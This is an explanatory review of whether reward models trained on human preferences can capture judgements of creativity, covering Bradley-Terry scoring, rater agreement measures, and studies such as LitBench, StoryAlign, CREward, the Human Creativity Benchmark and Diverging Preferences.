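# Can a Reward Model Capture Human Judgements of Creativity?

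## Creative judgements and how a reward model is built from them

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to score work in place of a human judge. AI developers use reward models mainly to rank several outputs and keep the best, and to provide the score in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system changes to earn higher scores. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do the scoring by checking whether the answer is right or the code runs. Stories can't be checked this way, which *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for story generation, gives as the reason progress has been harder in writing. Reward models for stories therefore have to learn mainly from past human preferences.

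People's preferences differ. Suppose two writers answer the same prompt, and ten readers each pick the story they find more creative. Six pick story A and four pick story B. A standard reward model gives each story a single score, so a model trained on these choices will score A higher. That may be a fair summary if the four who chose B read carelessly, but if they reliably prefer B's kind of story, the higher score for A is wrong for them.

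Splits this close are not unusual. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to pick the best and worst of a batch of machine-written stories for each prompt, then showed each pair to 10 to 13 crowd workers. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%.

### From choices to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces it to the matching of players in games, and the analogy helps: each story has a hidden strength, like a chess player's rating, and the stronger story wins more often but not always. If the two stories have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a reader prefers A is

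$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero gives 50%, a difference of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 1.4 for A and 1.0 for B reproduce the six-to-four split, and so do 101.4 and 101.0, so a score of 1.4 is not an absolute measure of a story's creativity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should test a reward model on comparisons held back from training and not interpret its raw score.

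To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then train it on pairs in which a person has chosen one text and rejected the other. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

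$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

With the scores 1.4 and 1.0, each of the six readers who chose A contributes a loss of about 0.51, and each of the four who chose B contributes about 0.91, for an average of 0.67. Widening the gap to 2 lowers the loss to 0.13 for each of the six but raises it to 2.13 for each of the four, and the average rises to 0.93. The average is lowest at a gap of about 0.4, where the predicted chance matches the real split, so the formula recovers the 60% when it is given all ten votes.

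The reward model usually does not get all ten judgements. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a single annotator usually judges each pair, while developers want to predict the fraction of all users who would prefer one answer. If that annotator is one of the six in the majority, the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.4 to 0.13 at 2 and below 0.01 at 5. Only other annotators' choices on similar pairs can limit the gap.

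Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. This drop is in the expected direction, but the sample is small, the prompts are general rather than specifically creative, and the estimates are annotators' guesses, not the measured preferences of ten people.

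Two limits remain however many votes a developer collects. First, a 60% probability that readers prefer A to B does not show whether six in ten always prefer A and four always prefer B, or all ten waver and lean slightly towards A. Second, one score per story cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes. This can happen even when each reader's ranking is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three stories the same score, although none of the readers ranks them equally.

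### Where the judgements come from

Researchers can ask people for judgements or find judgements that people have already made. Psychologists typically ask experts for ratings. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) worked with over 7,000 solutions to science and engineering design problems. At least three experts had rated each solution for originality from one to five. Such ratings are compact, but two people who find a solution equally original can score it differently. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, likewise argues that an absolute score such as "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that choosing between two texts comes more naturally.

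Some studies collect both comparisons and ratings. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professional designers, video editors and other creatives judge AI-generated adverts, brand images, videos, web pages and apps. For each prompt, an evaluator picked a winner from each of the six possible pairs of outputs from four models, then rated every output from one to five on three scales and explained the choices in writing.

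Ratings and rankings can both train a Bradley-Terry model once they are converted into pairs, but the conversion loses information. A story rated 5 and one rated 2 get the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels as a 5 and a 4. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 so that stronger preferences required a larger gap in scores, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

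Existing judgements, such as upvotes on a forum, are far more plentiful. Fein and colleagues built their dataset from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a shared prompt and readers upvote them. Earlier posts have longer to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

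Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, from jokes and short stories to patents and mathematical proofs. They distinguish community votes, gatekeeper verdicts (an editor accepts or rejects a text) and expert curation (a jury picks a few winners from a large pool). The features that predict success differ between these sources. Among academic papers, those that predict citations agreed only weakly with those that predict prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A reward model trained on popularity would therefore be fitted to somewhat different preferences from one trained on prizes.

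Some of the "human" judgements in this field also come from AI models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a reward model for storytelling, used AI models' votes to label much of its preference data and kept only the pairs on which the models largely agreed. Filters of this kind are common. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%, and *CREward* (2025), a reward model for creative images, leaves ties out of training. There is good reason to filter out close calls, because they are noisy, but a contested pair like A and B is then less likely to reach the reward model. If the test set has gone through the same filter, the measured accuracy will probably overstate how well the model handles close calls.

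### Scalar reward models, generative reward models and AI judges

The scorer described so far, which reads one text and outputs one number, is a scalar reward model. A generative reward model also learns from human choices but outputs its judgement as text. It typically receives both stories at once and writes "A" or "B", sometimes after a passage of reasoning. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or score works, perhaps with a rubric (a written list of criteria), but not trained on the judgements it is meant to predict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers generative reward models and AI judges under one heading, and the distinction can be unclear in practice. The difference in training matters here, though, because only a trained model has had the opportunity to learn preferences that aren't written in the prompt.

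Fein and colleagues compared scalar reward models, generative reward models and AI judges on the same Reddit pairs. The best scalar and generative reward models both matched the human choice 78% of the time. The best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it 73% of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation because AI judges tend to favor one position. Training the generative model to reason before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. The judges in this comparison date from early 2025, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

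### What raters are judging

Creativity researchers usually define a creative product as one that is both novel and valuable. This excludes random letters, which have no value, and a competent retelling of a familiar fairy tale, which isn't new. Some researchers add surprise as a third condition. The two-part definition is fairly widely accepted, although *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, a conceptual analysis, finds two ambiguities in it.

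Novelty itself can be divided into several qualities. Laverghetta and colleagues asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions for originality and for how uncommon, remote from everyday ideas and clever they were. The ratings correlated with one another at between 0.45 and 0.67, so the raters were treating these as related but separate qualities. Psychologists often let raters use their own criteria, as in the consensual assessment technique, which relies on experts who judge independently.

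Creativity in this sense differs from both writing quality, such as clear prose and a coherent plot, and how much readers like a text. Most readers can prefer a polished genre story that isn't especially creative to an experimental one that is strikingly new. Many datasets record a single choice but not which of the three it reflects. *RLMR* (2025), which trains models for creative writing, uses a Bradley-Terry reward model built on 200,000 samples in which people picked the better response based on quality, adherence to the instructions, style and experience together. With a standard prompt for chat evaluation, AI judges give a single verdict based on half a dozen factors, including creativity, accuracy and level of detail.

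Upvotes measure liking, at best. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or surprising humor, and that grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories. This suggests that the votes reflect more than a preference for correct prose. The researchers also acknowledge that people upvote for social reasons and that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-class.

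Rating each quality separately can change the result. In the final stage of the advertising task, Hopkins and colleagues' evaluators gave two image models almost the same average score for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03), but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead compares only texts that are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, so that the choice has to depend on something else.

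### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Five measures recur in this research. Pairwise accuracy, correlation and AUC mostly measure how closely a scorer agrees with people, while Kendall's W and Krippendorff's alpha measure how closely people agree with each other.

| Measure | What it is | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the human choice first | 50% is guessing |
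| Correlation | How closely two sets of scores rise and fall together | 0 is no relation, 1 a perfect one |
| AUC | Chance that a randomly drawn preferred item ranks above a randomly drawn unpreferred one | 0.5 is guessing |
| Kendall's W | How similarly several raters rank the same works | 1 is identical rankings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance | 1 is full agreement, 0 is chance level |

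Pairwise accuracy depends on whether the majority's choice or each reader's choice counts as correct. If six of ten readers prefer story A to story B, a scorer that ranks A higher matches the majority's choice but only six of the ten readers' choices. No fixed ranking of the two stories could match more.

AUC does not need matched pairs, so it is useful for found judgements such as acceptances and prizes. Spangher and colleagues found that automatic correctness checks had an AUC of at most 0.55 when predicting which answers users of a mathematics forum accepted. This is barely better than chance, though one might expect correctness to determine which answers are accepted in mathematics.

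When raters' rankings are unrelated, Kendall's W averages one divided by the number of raters, which is 0.2 for five people rather than zero. Hopkins and colleagues, who assigned five evaluators to each domain, report that W for advertising images rose from 0.345 at the ideas stage to 0.549 at the final polish, where problems like bad typography are easy to spot. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333. By the final stage, all the pages worked, and evaluators increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

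Alpha is often low for creative work. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published values, including 0.12 for crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 texts were and 0.40 for seven joke writers rating 80 texts. But people can share preferences even when alpha is low. At the ideas stage for landing pages, Hopkins and colleagues' evaluators concentrated their choices strongly on one output per prompt, yet alpha for the ratings of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model, was slightly below zero. This is probably because alpha measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of ratings, which is small when nearly all of a model's pages get good marks.

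### Two views of the split vote

Fein and colleagues assume that human preferences for creative work converge, so a reward model can learn a shared standard from enough good data. Hopkins and colleagues argue that disagreement among professionals often reflects real differences in taste, which a single score erases.

These views lead to different predictions about the ten readers. Would the four who chose B choose it again next month? Has a reward model that prefers A, as the other six did, learned what makes A good, or only that A is longer and smoother? Would a model that preserves the six-to-four split, or a panel of AI judges, predict new readers' choices better than a single score? If developers train a writing model to raise its score, will readers also like its stories more?

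## The view that creative quality is shared and can be learned

On this view, when many people judge the same works, their choices depend partly on something most of them share, even if they don't always agree, and a model can learn this shared part from examples. The six-to-four split between stories A and B would then be a noisy measurement of a real difference. Another ten readers might split seven to three or five to five, but across many groups more readers would choose A, and a reward model that scores A higher would have learned something true about the two stories.

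This view needs evidence that independent judges agree more than they would by chance, and that a model trained on some judgements can predict others it hasn't seen. Psychologists have been collecting evidence of agreement for over forty years, while most of the evidence on prediction dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Agreement without a rubric

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique in 1982. Jeffries (2012) describes it in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* as a radical departure from the norms of the time, because it relied on subjective judgement instead of looking for an objective measure. Under Amabile's working definition, a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is. Appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain, such as poets for poems.

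The procedure follows from the definition. Judges work alone, without training or discussion. They see the works in different random orders and rate them relative to one another, not against the best work in the field. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether judges distinguish creativity from these qualities. The task has to be open-ended and shouldn't depend heavily on special skills. Amabile's tasks included making collages and writing short poems.

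The judges receive no definition of creativity. They may not know why one work strikes them as more creative than another, and as Jeffries explains, the technique doesn't require them to. Because they also work alone, their agreement most likely means they are responding to something in the works. If they had followed a rubric or talked to each other, agreement might only show that they had followed the same instructions or influenced each other.

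Experts in one field may instead agree because they have had similar training. The technique can't separate a quality of the work from a taste that the field teaches its members. This matters less for a reward model than for a theory of creativity, since the model only has to predict the judgement, wherever it comes from. But it means a standard shared among poets may not extend to other readers.

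Amabile tested the technique in a series of studies over five years, and Fein and colleagues cite her finding that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose. Later researchers asked 13 experts to compare 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. The experts' ratings were still highly consistent, even though the students had written the pieces for a wide variety of school assignments. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the technique, Cseh and Jeffries note that researchers consider it a "gold standard", although its reliability depends on the procedure used.

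"Highly consistent" describes the panel here, and any two of its members may agree much less. Researchers usually report reliability, which estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size. If the ratings of two judges correlate at $r$ on average, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Suppose two judges correlate at only 0.3. The average of three such judges has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 13 has a reliability of 0.85. Individual experts can therefore differ a lot while large panels produce nearly the same ranking. The shared-standard view predicts this because it treats each rating as having a common part and an individual part, and averaging removes most of the individual part. However, the calculation is the same whether the individual part is carelessness or a settled preference,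 so we can't infer which it is from high reliability.

Judges sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. In *A CAT with caveats*, a study of graphic design, 16 professional designers rated 60 artworks for creativity. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the designers to discount technical execution. Agreement was acceptable in both groups but higher in the group given this instruction. This suggests that a dataset that only records which work people prefer will understate how much they agree about creativity.

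Psychologists have also automated some of this scoring. Older programs measure how far an answer is in meaning from the prompt, so "grind it into pigment" counts as a more original use for a brick than "build a wall". Newer ones are language models trained on people's originality ratings, which effectively makes them reward models. They usually learn from the average of several raters' scores, and so rely on the same assumption that the average is the right target. However, they mostly score answers of a few words, and a short story can succeed or fail in many more ways.

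### LitBench: learning from Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues start from Amabile's finding and add that creative-writing degrees at different institutions assign very similar books. They take this as a sign that preferences for creative work converge. The similarity may also come from teachers copying one another's reading lists. If there is a shared standard, a large collection of ordinary readers' votes should reflect it, even though no single vote is reliable.

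Reddit meets few of Amabile's conditions. Voters are not chosen for their expertise, they can often see how a story is doing before they vote, and nobody asks them about creativity. LitBench tries to make up for this by filtering on upvotes, posting times and story length.

These filters made a large difference. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so a program that only counted words could have reached 65% accuracy. They also trained a small reward model on looser versions of the data. With 395,000 pairs but no rule about posting times, its accuracy on the LitBench test stopped improving at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs and the timing rule but no length balancing, it stopped at 70%, and the model strongly favored longer stories. The same model did better when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs, as one would expect if the votes contain a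 real preference that timing and length partly hide.

The best evidence that the preference can be learned is a comparison of two eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The one prompted to act as a judge matched the votes 58% of the time, and the one trained on the pairs matched them 78% of the time. All the training stories date from before 2023 and all 2,480 test pairs from 2023 or later, so the trained model wasn't recalling stories it had seen. The preferences of earlier voters also held for later ones.

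To see which qualities won votes, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's numerical representation of a text into features people can interpret. Stories did better if they showed the protagonist's inner thoughts, played with the act of storytelling or had witty or dark dialogue. They did worse if they paused to explain an invented world. A simple model with 32 such features predicted 61% of the votes. These are recognizable literary qualities, which counts against the idea that upvotes measure only popularity. But they account for only 11 of the 28 percentage points by which the full reward model beats guessing.

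Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning made their generative reward model less accurate by adding noise. The source of the reasoning may also have contributed, because the model learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which matched the votes only 70% of the time. Learning to reason like a weaker judge may well have brought the model's verdicts closer to that judge's.

### Newer scores on the same test

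Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to improve the reward model's reasoning itself. They trained a helper model on 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques. This helper lists the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover, and a second helper checks whether the reward model's critique covers each point, misses it or gets it wrong. During training, a wrong verdict earns zero, and a correct verdict earns one plus a bonus for the quality of the critique. Another 48,000 comparisons, some from LitBench, had only a label for the preferred text.

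On the LitBench test, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 67.0% before this training and 69.6% after it. Trained without the bonus for good critiques, it scored 67.2%, so rewarding reasons that resemble people's seems to help a little. But the same model scored 69.3% with direct preference optimisation, a simpler training method. The two methods differ by about six of the 2,480 pairs, too few to show that the critiques helped with stories in particular.

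Li and colleagues also tested six publicly available reward models on LitBench. These scored between 57.4% and 69.8%, well below the 78% reached by Fein and colleagues' specialized models. The gap does not undermine the 78% figure, since Fein and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit stories, whereas a general reward model has to judge everything from chat answers to code. But if people applied one broad standard of quality everywhere, one might expect the general models to score higher, so some of what the specialized models learned is probably the taste of one forum.

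### From Reddit votes to new readers

The LitBench human study tests more directly whether the reward model learned something that other readers share. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers in the US and UK chose between the stories the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The first version of the paper, by Fein and colleagues, reports that the workers preferred the top-ranked stories by 57% to 41%, and the version published in March 2026 gives 56.4% to 43.6%. According to the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance in this study.

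Workers probably did prefer the top-ranked story, but only weakly. If the scores in a batch roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 stories lie about four times as far apart as two stories picked at random. With a gap this wide, workers should have preferred the top-ranked story by much more than 13 to 16 points if the scorer had captured a strong shared standard. Forty pairs with 10 to 13 workers each also give only around 400 to 520 choices, so the margin of error is nearly five points either way even if every choice was independent.

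A defender of the view has two plausible replies. First, the 78% and the 57% measure different things. Upvotes combine many readers' reactions, whereas the human study counts each worker's choice separately, so individual variation pulls the 57% towards 50%. Second, 64 stories that similar AI models wrote for one prompt may be much alike, and the reward model can spread them out on its scale even if readers see little difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories. Both replies also imply that the scores are little help in predicting how strongly an individual reader will prefer one AI-written story to another.

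Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five writing-quality benchmarks from other researchers. It reached 67% on one of them and between 47% and 54% on the other four, which is close to guessing. Some loss was to be expected, because those benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts of AI-generated text and the model was trained on whole stories written by people. Still, the model can't have learned a general standard of good writing if it can't distinguish a better draft from a worse one. The evidence supports the narrower view that a model can learn what a particular community agrees on about a particular kind of text.

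### StoryReward: choosing among four stories

*StoryAlign*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, introduces a test meant to reach beyond a single forum. For each of 1,133 prompts, a scorer has to pick the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. GPT-4o, the strongest existing model tested, scored 66.3%. The paper's own reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0% when built on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

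StoryReward scored 78.8% on creativity and GPT-4o scored 63.7%, one of the widest gaps. The creativity scores cover the 292 prompts on which the winning story's lead was clearest on that quality. The base model also mattered, since the same training data gave only 61.4% overall when the researchers started from a Llama model.

These figures are weaker evidence of a shared human standard than they look, because people made few of the judgements from scratch. The test has three parts:

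| Prompts | How the researchers chose the winner |
|---|---|
| 509 | They presumed that a human-written story was better than three AI-written ones, and annotators confirmed it. |
| 394 | Four AI judges ranked the stories, and annotators checked the ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the AI ranking stood. |
| 230 | The AI judges disagreed strongly, so annotators did the ranking. |

The researchers also dropped 91 prompts on which annotators weren't sure the human-written story was best. As a result, a scorer can do well on much of this test by agreeing with other AI models or by recognizing human prose.

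The training data raises a similar problem. Of roughly 100,000 pairs, only about 6,000 compare two human-written stories by how many readers they attracted on Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 compare a human-written story with a version that the researchers asked an AI to damage, for instance by giving it an ending that no longer fits the plot. In another 10,000, both stories are AI continuations, but the AI had the human original as a guide when it wrote the winning one. For the rest, either an AI model picked the better story or the researchers assumed that a larger model writes better than a smaller one.

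The researchers knew that the model might learn shortcuts. In an early attempt, they used the original human continuations as the winners, and the trained model scored below 30%. They suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and AI prose instead of story quality, so they switched to AI continuations with a human guide. StoryReward may still rely partly on such differences. Human writers tend to mix very short and very long sentences, and the stories it selected had more of this mix than the correct answers did.

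A second experiment avoids part of this difficulty. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, so there was no human prose to recognize. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator resolved their disagreements. The researchers then used StoryReward and five general-purpose reward models to each pick a story. The annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick above the other model's in 68% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and below it in 14% to 26%.

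This is stronger support for the view because people ranked every story and the stories came from a single source. It shows that training on stories helps a model find the ones that careful readers rate highly, but not how widely those ratings are shared, since the senior annotator's decisions reduced two opinions to one before the comparison.

### CREward: learning from an AI model and checking against people

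*CREward*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, studies pictures of objects instead of stories. It gives each image separate scores for geometry (such as the shape of a chair), material, texture and overall creativity. This fits the shared-standard view well, because people may agree about one aspect of a design and disagree about another.

The researchers first selected 25 images, including five ordinary ones, for each of five kinds of object (chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases). Five annotators with at least four years of design training compared 100 pairs per object and said which image was more creative in each respect. The researchers ranked the images by how often they won. The annotators agreed most about geometry, where their rankings correlated at 0.71 on average, and least about texture, at 0.46.

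The reward model learned from 5,000 other pairs labeled by Gemma 3, an openly available AI model, and not from any of these judgements. The researchers then compared its rankings with the designers' average, and the correlations ranged from 0.59 for geometry to 0.76 for texture.

*CREward* sets these numbers beside the correlations between individual designers, and on that basis the model seems to understand texture far better than the designers understand each other. But the average of five people is an easier target than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. A fairer benchmark is how well a sixth designer would match the average of the five. If two designers correlate at $r$, the expected value is roughly

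$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1 + 4r)/5}}$$

| Aspect | Two designers | Sixth designer against the average (estimate) | *CREward* against the average | Gemini 2.5 Flash against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On these estimates, the reward model would beat a sixth designer on texture, come close on material and fall well short on geometry and overall creativity. The texture result is uncertain because it rests on 125 images and varied considerably between objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a judge without training it on creativity, comes close to the estimate for a designer on geometry and matches it on material.

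The comparison with human judgements therefore shows that an AI model's labels can reflect much of what trained designers agree on, and that a small model can learn this from the labels. The reward model even matched the designers slightly better than Gemma 3 did, perhaps because training on thousands of labels smoothed out some of Gemma's mistakes. But only the human judgements showed where the labels could be trusted, and they came from five people with similar training. The images were also easier to rank correctly than equally ambitious designs would be, because the researchers picked them to cover different levels of creativity and added ordinary ones.

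The designers' rankings for overall creativity followed their rankings for geometry most closely, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.58 for texture. The designers agreed with each other most on geometry, but the reward model matched them least there, which helps to explain the model's low overall figure. The researchers acknowledge that the model gives novelty more weight than value, because they assumed a minimum visual quality in the training comparisons. It can give a high score to a strange image that doesn't work as a chair or a vase, so they recommend pairing it with a separate measure of value when the quality of the images is in doubt.

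## The view that disagreement is taste and a single score erases it

On this view, the four readers who chose story B look for different things in a story than the majority does, and they would choose B again next month. A reward model that scores A higher would mispredict the same minority's preference every time.

The full argument against a single score has four steps:

1. Competent judges often disagree about creative work.
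2. They disagree because their tastes differ and not because they are careless, so they have reasons for their choices and would make much the same ones again.
3. An average of their judgements therefore describes a judge who may not exist.
4. A model trained on that average favors work that few people dislike over work that some people love.

Defenders of a shared standard can accept that competent judges disagree. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023) say in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* that some disagreement about originality is inevitable even among reliable judges. The dispute is over how much of this disagreement is taste and what averaging the judges' scores does to it.

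Suppose readers divide equally into fans of horror, comedy and experimental fiction. Each group rates a story in its own genre 5 out of 5 and stories in the other two genres 1, and everyone gives a competent, conventional story a 3. The conventional story is nobody's favorite, but it has the highest average rating, 3.0 against 2.3 for each of the others. It also wins two-thirds of the pairwise votes against each of them, so a Bradley-Terry model would rank it first too.

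This result depends on how tastes are distributed. If six readers love A, four love B and all ten find the conventional story passable, A beats the conventional story by six votes to four. The score then favors the majority's taste, which is unfair to the minority in a different way. So even if disagreement is entirely a matter of taste, a reward model won't necessarily prefer bland work.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

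Hopkins and colleagues designed their benchmark to record agreement and disagreement separately. The 28 evaluators, who judged AI-generated work in five domains, came from 13 countries and belonged to Contra, a network of freelance creatives.

The prompts covered three stages of a creative job. At the ideas stage, evaluators looked for a direction worth developing. At the mockup stage, AI models turned a direction into a more concrete design, and at the final stage the models made specific edits. Evaluators rated each output on how faithfully it followed the prompt, how usable it would be in professional work and how visually appealing it was. The researchers expected evaluators to agree most about whether an output followed the prompt, which they could check, and least about visual appeal.

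Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, rose for advertising images and fell for landing pages. The table also gives p-values from the Friedman test, which checks whether the four models' ratings differ more than expected by chance. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

| Stage | W, advertising images | p-value | W, landing pages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
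| Ideas | 0.345 | 0.001 | 0.484 | below 0.001 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.006 | 0.293 | 0.37 |
| Final | 0.549 | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.47 |

The written reasons help explain the rise for advertising images. Typography, where faults are easy to spot, made up 3% of mentions at the ideas stage and about 34% at the final stage. Evaluators disagreed more about style. One compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, while another found the same image heavy and cheap-looking.

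Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree about faults they can check and disagree about style. They recommend that developers make models reliably avoid the checkable faults but let users adjust style to their own taste.

### Different tastes or similar quality?

The landing pages are harder to interpret. By the final stage, all the models' average ratings were between about 3.9 and 4.4, and the Friedman test showed no clear difference between them. Evaluators may have had opposing tastes that cancelled out, or they may have seen little difference between the pages. Either would produce a low W and a high p-value. The written reasons suggest taste, but evaluators had to pick a winner from every pair, and someone who has to choose between two equally good pages can cite little except personal preference.

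Krippendorff's alpha is ambiguous in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues calculated it for each model at each stage in each domain, and 22 of the 60 values are below 0.1, including 10 of the 12 for landing pages. A larger panel doesn't remove the ambiguity. The company Springboards collected 11,012 comparisons of ideas from 678 industry professionals and found no clear winner among 16 AI models, which fits either explanation.

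The researchers also report that evaluators agreed more about whether outputs followed the prompt than about visual appeal. This comparison matters most for their conclusion, but their tables show agreement by model, not by rating scale. By the final stage, ratings for usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, so evaluators weren't separating professional standards from taste very sharply.

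A Bradley-Terry model would rank GPT Image 1.5 first for brand images at the ideas stage. This is probably because Gemini 3 Image's work was uneven in quality, rather than because it divided taste and a single score favored more inoffensive work. GPT Image won 63% of its head-to-head comparisons and Gemini only 49%. Gemini has the higher win rate in the paper's main table, 38% to GPT Image's 33%, but the four models' rates add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of first places. Alpha for Gemini's images was 0.59, among the highest in the study, so evaluators largely agreed about which of them were good and which were poor.

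All these figures come from around five evaluators in each domain, so one person with unusual taste can noticeably shift the results. The researchers acknowledge that the small panel limits statistical significance.

The size of the dataset is also unclear. Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses, but the files they released contain 3,174 pairwise choices, 2,116 rows of ratings and 2,247 written responses. The difference in ratings may come from how they were counted, since each row covers three scales and the file could hold up to 6,348 ratings. The pairwise choices would nearly match if the researchers counted each one twice, once for each model, but the gap in written responses has no obvious explanation.

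Contra also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data*, a sales page for AI companies, offers the judgements of Contra's freelancers for training models and describes taste as the missing signal. If professional taste can't be reduced to one standard, AI companies have reason to buy more of these judgements. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and other researchers can check it against the public data.

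Despite its name, Contra's published *Human Creativity Benchmark* has no rating scale for originality and creativity, though an earlier web page for it listed one. Its results therefore concern disagreement about which designs are useful and attractive more than about which are creative.

### Diverging Preferences: how reward models handle a split

Hopkins and colleagues didn't train a reward model on their evaluators' choices, so their study can't show what a single score does to disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tested this on general chat requests in *Diverging Preferences*. At the time, public preference datasets usually had one label per pair, because either only one person had judged it or the developers had combined several judgements. The researchers released the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2,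 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What annotators disagreed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
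|---|---|---|
| Which reading of an ambiguous prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because of the AI's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
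| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements and that over 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Their findings challenge the usual practice of treating minority votes as mistakes, but are weaker evidence about creative taste, because aesthetic taste, the closest category, contributed to only 14% and 22% of disagreements. One such disagreement was over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

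The categories also describe differences between the responses, from which the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement. A tired annotator who picked the shorter answer to finish sooner would probably count as having a preference about length. The taxonomy therefore shows what people could reasonably have disagreed about, but not that each would make the same choice again.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On new pairs, they measured the chance of winning that the model gave to whichever response it favored. This averaged 79% when annotators had agreed, 80% when they had disagreed, and 82% when each response had annotators who strongly preferred it. A developer therefore couldn't have told from the scores alone whether annotators had agreed.

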